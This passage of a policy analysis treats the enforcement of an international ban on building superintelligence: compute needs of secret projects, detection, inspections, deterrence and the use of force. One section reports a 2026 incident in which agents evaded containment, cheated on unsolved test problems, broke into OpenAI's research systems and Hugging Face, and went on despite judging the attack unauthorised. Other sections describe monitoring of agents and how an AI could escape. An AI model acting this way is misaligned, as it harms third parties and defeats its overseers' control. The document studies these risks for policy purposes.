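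The table applies these figures to a hidden team of 50 people and assumes each chip performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second. The last two columns are alternatives, since the project would have to choose between many experiments and one large run.

| Total chips | AI use per person per day | Chips running agents | Chips left | Experiments of 10^22 FLOP in a year | Time for one run of GPT-4's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
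| 1,000 | $600 | 420 | 580 | 730 | 2.7 years |
| 1,000 | $7,000 | 4,900 needed | None | – | – |
| 10,000 | $600 | 420 | 9,580 | 12,100 | 2 months |
| 10,000 | $7,000 | 4,900 | 5,100 | 6,400 | 4 months |

With 1,000 chips, the team could get only moderate help from agents, and even that would take almost half of its computing power. With 10,000, it could use agents as intensively as OpenAI's heavy users and still do plenty of training.

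Barnett found that many useful discoveries need only small experiments. Agents do best on small experiments with a clear score. But a method found this way may bring little benefit without a large training run. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a project with a fixed amount of computing power eventually stops improving, however good its methods become. They also suggest, however, that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because companies kept paying for larger runs, in which case a team with 1,000 chips would look for methods that suit that number. Nobody has tested this over a long period without growth in computing power.

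Even limited help could shorten the breakout time considerably. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government needs five years of research to build a forbidden system, and that AI makes 60 percent of the work ten times faster:

breakout time = 5 years × (0.4 + 0.6/10) = 2.3 years

If investigators have a 20 percent chance of finding the project each year, their chance of catching it in time falls from 67 to 40 percent. Speeding up the agents further would save little time, because the human part of the work alone takes two years. AI could shorten the project much further only once it could do that part too.

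Authorities who wait for full automation before they worry would therefore react too late. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR similarly argues that Anthropic's risk report overlooks how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

### Would a secret project be more careless?

Keeping agents under control takes computing power and skilled people. In one week of July 2026, Anthropic used about 6 percent of its research computing power for safety. An automatic monitor checks every action by the agents on the company's main platform, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 actions. A second system flags roughly 100,000 records a week for further review, and staff look at about 50 of the most serious.

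Anthropic examined more than a billion agent decisions that month, so the monitor must have blocked over 21,000 actions. A hidden project with 600 similar agents, a fiftieth of Anthropic's number, would attempt about 430 such actions a month. Many might be harmless, but without a monitor they would all go ahead. A team of 50 would probably have few safety specialists to spare, and the researchers most worried about AI would be the least likely to join.

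Outsiders couldn't make up for this. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators about as much access as its own employees have. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators of AI accidents to be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. A hidden project could not give outsiders any of this access without revealing itself.

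Fear of exposure would also discourage the project from reporting an accident. If a government lost control of AI agents, the owners of other computer networks would urgently need a warning, but the government would have the same reason to lie as the Soviet government had after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. The project's staff might also hide mistakes if they feared punishment.

The argument from haste is less convincing because companies are also in a hurry, and a secret project under a working ban might have no close rival. If the yearly chance of detection were 20 percent, a two-week pause for safety would raise the risk of being caught by less than one percentage point. The project could accept that added risk, but it would be tempted to skip a year of careful testing.

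A secret project would also have a selfish reason to contain its agents, because an escaped agent could lead investigators to the project. The project could keep its chips off the internet entirely, but it would still have to bring in software and data.

### What happened at OpenAI in July 2026?

Even a well-staffed laboratory can fail to contain its agents. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with weaker safeguards than it uses for the public. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents worked together, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

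Nobody had told the agents to attack either company. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 test problems, and agents stuck on those problems looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. OpenAI later found that earlier training had reinforced similar cheating. Agents also adopted goals from one another. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, but carried on.

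OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. One team saw warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realise what those signs meant. OpenAI discovered the full extent of the activity only after an alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly reported a break-in. A small secret team with less monitoring could easily take longer to notice something similar.

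OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate at its offices for a few days and limited them to one week of the events, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The researchers had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected any. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said the AI analysis often accepted the agents' own reasoning too readily.

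The incident is strong evidence that containment can fail, but much weaker evidence that AI is close to taking over. The agents were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI stopped them once it found out. OpenAI says they did not affect its customers' data. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover." That is a personal impression, and nobody has a way to measure how close AI is to a takeover.

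### Are a small project's systems too weak to escape?

A small project that trains its own model from scratch would have a weaker model, so its accidents would do less harm. With 1,000 chips, it would need more than a year and a half to match GPT-4, which is far behind the models in the Hugging Face incident.

But a small project can download a better model. The main model in the incident was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open ones, to have comparable abilities soon. The number of agents would also be achievable. Suppose 16 H100s process 1,000 tokens a second, as in the previous section, and each agent uses 50 tokens a second. Those chips could run 20 agents, and 960 chips could run 1,200. The reply is therefore fairly reassuring about a group with 16 chips, but not about one with 1,000.

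A ban would make it harder for an escaped system to survive. To keep running after its owners switched off their machines, it would need other powerful chips, probably more than a dozen for a trillion-weight model. If most chips were at monitored sites, the system would have few places to copy itself without someone noticing. It could still do a lot of damage before its owners stopped it.

The project might, however, use its weak models to build stronger ones. According to The Decoder, Anthropic is concerned that when AI systems build their successors, rare faults could become more common and harder to understand until people lose control. A small team that left most of its engineering to AI agents would have few people able to notice such faults.

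### At what level of ability would each danger begin?

AI agents have already begun to speed up AI research in useful ways, since as of mid-2026 they can do much of the engineering. MIRI's 2025 judgment that existing models did not obviously have this ability is now hard to defend for the best closed models, and open models are only months behind.

Self-sustaining acceleration would be much more dangerous, and forecasts of when it might arrive differ widely. Scher and colleagues want a ban to start before AI can automate AI research, and they cite independent experts whose median dates for that milestone range from 2028 to 2033. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. In a 2025 survey, experts gave a 20 percent chance that AI's growth in effective computing would triple in speed by 2029,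 and skilled forecasters gave only 8 percent. These forecasts assume that companies keep adding chips. A hidden project that relied on its own research would probably take longer, but one that stole a company's model could catch up at once.

Systems as capable as today's can also escape control temporarily, as the Hugging Face incident proved. To escape permanently, a system would have to find new computers, hide for long periods and resist attempts to shut it down. No publicly known system has done all of this outside a test. The ability required could be slightly or far above that of the 2026 agents, and a secret project might not know that its agents had reached it until they had escaped.

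## What can be done when a violation is suspected?

Governments that find signs of a secret project have to choose a response before they are sure. MIRI's draft sets out steps that begin with a formal question and can end with an air strike.

### From a tip to an inspection

Suppose American analysts notice odd cooling equipment at a Chinese factory, and an informant says the building holds 10,000 undeclared chips. The United States can pass this to the coalition's technical body, which collects intelligence from all members. It can also question China formally. Under the timetable Scher and colleagues propose, China has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention, their model, allows ten days.

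If the United States isn't satisfied with the explanation, it can ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection. Once the Council agrees, China must open the factory within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials from another member may watch the site and search anyone who leaves. Both governments have to approve the inspectors, who may report only what concerns the agreement.

Even if everyone meets the deadlines, about six days pass between the complaint and the visit. At the speed the draft assumes, 10,000 chips could do five times as much computation as the Strict Threshold in that time. The United States could avoid most of the delay by going straight to the Council, but China has a veto there and would be less likely to agree before anyone had heard its side.

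The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. In the earlier invented example, about 220 buildings each triggered false alarms from two or more sources. At 20 a year, visiting them all would take 11 years. The limit protects countries from harassment, but investigators need good leads before they request an inspection.

### From sanctions to force

If the Council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include cyberattacks on the project, seizure of its chips and military strikes on its buildings. Except in an emergency, members should first try trade restrictions, limits on the violator's assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

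A member may attack without the Council's permission, but only if it has "credible evidence" that someone is breaking the agreement, or is about to, in order to build superintelligence. It must publicly name its targets and say when it will stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The Council reviews the attack afterwards, and the other members promise in advance not to retaliate if it is measured.

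That promise would be hard to rely on. A country outside the agreement would never have made it, and a member whose data centre has just been destroyed may not feel bound by it. The legal basis for using force is also doubtful. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", but training a model is not an armed attack. Israel claimed self-defence after it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid.

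Many treaties leave the threat of force unstated. Scher and colleagues prefer to write it down because they think a clear threat deters better, and because written rules make abuse easier to identify.

### Would the threat deter anyone?

A state can deter a violation by making it likely to fail, which is deterrence by denial, or by making the violator suffer for it, which is deterrence by punishment. Chip controls work by denial and sanctions by punishment. If a project that investigators catch gains nothing, the penalty has to satisfy this condition:

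penalty > value of success × chance of success / chance of being caught

At the 20 percent yearly detection rate used in earlier examples, a one-year project has an 80 percent chance of success. To deter it, the penalty would have to be more than four times what the violator hopes to gain. A five-year project has only a 33 percent chance, so a penalty of half the gain would be enough. Denying chips therefore makes punishment more effective, because it makes the project take longer. But if a government believes that superintelligence would let it dominate the world, there may be no penalty large enough to deter a quick attempt.

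*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. It is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which an attacker can expect to be destroyed in return. Any state that tried to gain dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The rivals could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the model's weights or make its chips fail more often. If that didn't work, they could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally fire missiles at the data centre itself or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

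Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this position. No defence can reliably protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and an underground one takes three to five times as long to build. To keep the standoff stable, they propose placing data centres far from cities, making each side's likely responses clear in advance and letting rivals inspect.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) finds that this plan falls short on several of seven conditions for successful deterrence. The most serious problem is the red line. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research by thousands of AI systems as an example, but automation grows gradually, so a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Its rivals would need inspections to see how close it was, but the plan relies on the threat of sabotage to get those inspections.

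Sabotage may also fail to stop a project. Developers track a model's progress closely during training and can return to an earlier saved copy if something damages it. In the war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept advancing, though more slowly. A state might therefore have to threaten much wider attacks to stop a determined rival, which would carry a greater risk of war.

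Critics and supporters also disagree about whether governments would act in time. Several critics, including Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt the plan. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, they argue that powerful states may lack the foresight to consider aggressive measures against a rival. The article replies that national security officials will understand the stakes. The record of secret weapons programmes supports neither side fully, since Israel acted early against Iraq and Syria while the United States let North Korea's programme continue.

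American policy could also weaken MAIM. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for the United States to use threats such as economic sanctions to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging American AI. If this deterrence worked perfectly, it would remove the mutual vulnerability that MAIM depends on.

MAIM suits a race between visible data centres better than it suits a ban, because nobody can sabotage a site they haven't found. MIRI would draw the red line much earlier, at chip factories and large groups of chips, which outsiders can observe, and its draft agreement later took this approach. Sabotage could still be useful under a ban, since a delay of a few months gives inspectors and diplomats more time.

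### How should the coalition treat states that stay out?

A country outside the agreement has broken no promise, so the coalition has to persuade it to join or limit what it can do alone. Besides the refusal to sell such countries chips and chipmaking equipment, MIRI proposes restricting raw materials and banning imports of their AI services. The import ban would stop companies in those countries from profiting by ignoring rules that their competitors have to follow.

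States that join would get access to the coalition's monitored data centres for socially useful work. Richer members would pay much of the cost of monitoring, which could otherwise discourage small countries from joining. Supervised computing is a good offer to a government that wants AI for hospitals or farming, but it would do little to persuade one that wants a weapon or fears losing access in its next dispute with Washington or Beijing.

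Researchers can also take their knowledge to a country that has not joined the agreement. The draft forbids members to assist banned research in any country, whether by funding, teaching or publishing. MIRI proposes that members threaten violators with arrest, discourage people with sensitive knowledge from visiting hostile states, and pay former AI developers to do safer research. The payments have a precedent in the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

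Paying researchers to stay is probably better than stopping them at the border, because people have a right to leave their country and a travel ban could make some of them more eager to go. It would also be cheap. Paying 500 leading researchers $1 million each would cost $500 million a year, about the price of 16,000 H100 chips in 2025.

### Leaving the agreement

A state must give 12 months' notice before withdrawing, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines. After it withdraws, it remains open to attack if it starts building superintelligence.

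A government that leaves the agreement because it wants to build superintelligence is unlikely to give up its chips first. If it had 100,000 chips at declared sites and expelled the inspectors, it could match GPT-4's training compute in less than a week. North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that notice periods and later sanctions may not be enough to stop such a government.

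Scher and colleagues mention stronger options. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, or use chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. States could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them. Any of these would work faster than sanctions. But the off switches would be tempting targets for hackers, and each government would worry that its rival might use them in an unrelated crisis.

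### Could middle powers start without the superpowers?

The draft depends on the United States and China, but one proposal would let middle powers begin without them. The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 percent of both the world's economic output and its population. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with non-members. They would also agree in advance on a penalty for crossing each red line, from sanctions to complete economic isolation, and impose it together so that no single member faced all the retaliation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right to use force in self-defence.

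The population requirement is harder to meet than the economic one. The European Union, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Canada and Australia produce well over a fifth of the world's output but have only about a tenth of its people. The coalition would need India or several other populous countries, few of which have much direct influence over AI chips.

The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan do have such influence, through their chip companies. Forethought instead recommends that they use it to help the United States stay ahead of China, and take advantage of the American need for their support. A country can't use the same factories both to help the United States and to embargo it. Taiwan relies on American help against a possible Chinese invasion, so it is unlikely to join such an embargo. Without Taiwan, the coalition could slow the expansion of chip production, but it couldn't stop the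 superpowers from using the chips they already own.

### What did earlier attacks achieve?

Three attacks on nuclear programmes show what force can delay and what it can provoke.

| Attack | Damage and delay | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's bombing of Osirak, 1981 | Destroyed the reactor before it started operating | Iraq began a larger secret programme to enrich uranium |
| Stuxnet, malware found in 2010 and attributed to the United States and Israel | Destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, with estimates of the delay from almost none to two years | Iran replaced the machines and expanded its own cyber forces |
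| Israeli and American strikes on Iran, June 2025 | Badly damaged the main enrichment sites, with early American estimates from a few months to two years | Iran fired missiles at Israel and an American base, and suspended cooperation with inspectors |

Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor is the clearest example of a strike that destroyed its target but made the wider problem worse. Inspectors had been visiting the reactor, and historians disagree about how useful it would have been for making a bomb. Inspectors largely missed the secret programme that followed the attack. A strike on a declared data centre could likewise persuade a government to build the next one in secret.

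Stuxnet was secret and killed nobody, but MIRI notes that it probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges within its reach. It also spread to computers in many other countries, where anyone could study its code. Malware written to damage AI chips could spread the same way and disable chips in lawful data centres.

The 2025 strikes did more physical damage, and the twelve days of fighting killed more people, roughly a thousand in Iran and about 30 in Israel. The strikes damaged the factories but left outsiders knowing less about the most important material. At the end of the year, inspectors still could not account for more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for several bombs with further processing.

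AI chips may be harder to replace than centrifuges. Iran made its own centrifuges, while a state without advanced chip factories would have to smuggle in new chips after an attack. Destroying 10,000 chips could set such a state back by years if the coalition's trade controls held. The same attack would set China back much less, because China could replace the chips from its own production.

### Targets that are harder to stop

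Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that firing missiles at a nuclear-armed violator's data centre would risk nuclear escalation. Even a cyberattack could be dangerous if the target mistook it for preparation for war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that some analysts fear advanced AI could find a rival's nuclear submarines or mobile missiles. Even if unfounded, that fear might make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

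The two countries best placed to cheat, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, so other states would probably limit their response to sanctions and covert sabotage. The strongest threat either country could make to the other may be to leave the agreement and resume its own development. That threat is believable, but carrying it out would restart the race the ban was meant to prevent.

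Sanctions and missiles are of little use against a group with no territory. If the group runs sixteen chips in a rented office, local police can seize the machines and arrest the owners without anyone attacking a country. When the local government is willing to help, this is the easiest kind of violator to stop once found. If the government protects the group, the coalition has to treat the government as a violator too.

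A model that someone has already copied is even harder to contain. A 1,000-gigabyte file fits on a single disk, so bombing the data centre that trained the model might leave copies elsewhere. Seizing chips would still limit how many copies could run and how much further anyone could train them. Against a semi-capable system, governments could also warn likely victims and repair the weaknesses it exploits, as they would after the release of a dangerous open-weight model. The draft's reasoning implies that it would already be too late to stop a hostile superintelligence.

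This makes early action more valuable. But the earlier a government acts, the less evidence it is likely to have.

### How much evidence justifies force?

The draft asks for "credible evidence" but doesn't say how strong it must be. A simple comparison of harms suggests that a government should attack if:

chance the violation is real × chance the attack stops it × harm prevented > harm done by the attack

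The result depends on how much harm the project could do. Suppose, with invented figures, that a real project would have a 10 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth, an attack would have a 50 percent chance of stopping it, and an attack would cause a million deaths on average, including deaths from any war it started. The formula would justify bombing a site with a 0.25 percent chance of housing a real project, even though 399 out of 400 such sites would have no such project.

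Governments should not follow that rule, because its inputs are guesses and it ignores the effects of repeated mistaken attacks. Countries whose data centres were wrongly destroyed would leave the agreement and hide their next ones, raising the risk the attacks were meant to reduce. The rule also treats an immediate attack as the only alternative to doing nothing.

Waiting for more evidence is often much safer than attacking immediately. In an earlier example, one alarm from three sources left a 24 percent chance that a hidden site existed. If a real project is equally likely to finish at any time in the next year, it has about a 4 percent chance of finishing during a two-week wait. The overall risk of acting too late is about 1 percent, while an immediate attack has a 76 percent chance of hitting an innocent site. If the project is equally likely to finish at any time in the next month instead,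 the overall risk of acting too late rises to about 12 percent. Investigators therefore need to know how far along a suspected project is as well as whether it exists.

Governments can also match each response to what they know. The table gives one reasonable scale of responses to a suspected large project in a state without nuclear weapons.

| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| One uncertain sign | Closer surveillance and a request for an explanation |
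| Two independent signs | Challenge inspection |
| Two independent signs and a refused inspection | Sanctions and a halt to sales of chips and computing |
| Documents, witnesses or inspectors confirm the project | Seizure of the chips, or sabotage if the state resists |
| Confirmation that it is close to a system that could cause a global catastrophe, after other measures have failed or when there is no time for them | Military strike |

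Sanctions are easier to reverse than bombing, so governments can accept a higher risk of error with them. The final row requires evidence about the system being built, because a training run just above 10^24 FLOP would produce a model weaker than those the ban leaves in use, and bombing a country over it would be disproportionate.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggests a much harsher approach for leaders who see superintelligence as an existential threat. These leaders would demand that other countries prove they aren't building it, and would threaten to destroy the AI infrastructure of any that didn't. A country can open its declared sites, but it can't prove that it has no hidden ones. Iraq faced a similar demand in 2003, when it no longer had the weapons it was accused of hiding. The burden of proof should therefore stay with the accuser, although a state that blocks inspections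 gives others good reason to demand more.

Accusers also need to persuade others without exposing their informants. The draft requires an attacker to explain its purpose and targets in public, but not to publish its evidence. A small group of experts from several countries could examine the secret evidence before any non-urgent attack. This review would delay the attack by a few days and could catch a mistake like the one about Iraq's aluminium tubes.

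### Should authorities build a project to compare with?

Governments could more easily judge how long they can wait before acting if they knew what a hidden project could achieve. One suggestion is to run a closely supervised "shadow" project with only as many chips as a secret one might have. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute discusses the idea but takes no firm position on it.

The case for a shadow project gets stronger the longer the ban lasts. After ten years, officials might have no idea whether a team with 10,000 chips was months or decades from a dangerous system. A supervised team could find out, much as companies hire people to break into their own computers. If the team made little progress, governments could take more time to investigate each suspected violation. If it advanced quickly, they could lower the chip limits before someone else made the same progress.

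But the shadow project would have to do the research that the ban forbids. If international supervision were enough to make that research safe, the ban would be largely unnecessary. The project could lose control of its system, and thieves could steal its methods. Its work might even give a secret project the discoveries it needed.

The project's results would also be hard to interpret. Nobody would know how many chips had escaped monitoring, so nobody would know how many to give the project. A failed attempt wouldn't prove that a different team with better ideas would fail too. A government might therefore be alarmed by a success but not reassured by a failure, in which case the project could make it more willing to attack but not less.

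A smaller version seems more sensible. The draft already lets the technical body test models that developers train within the limits, which would show whether permitted training was becoming more efficient. A supervised team could go slightly further by repeating published methods on small sets of chips and measuring how much computing power each ability requires. It would not invent new methods, and it would stop before its models exceeded the abilities of existing ones. The results would help governments estimate what an ordinary team could do with stolen or smuggled chips, though they would reveal little about a secret breakthrough.
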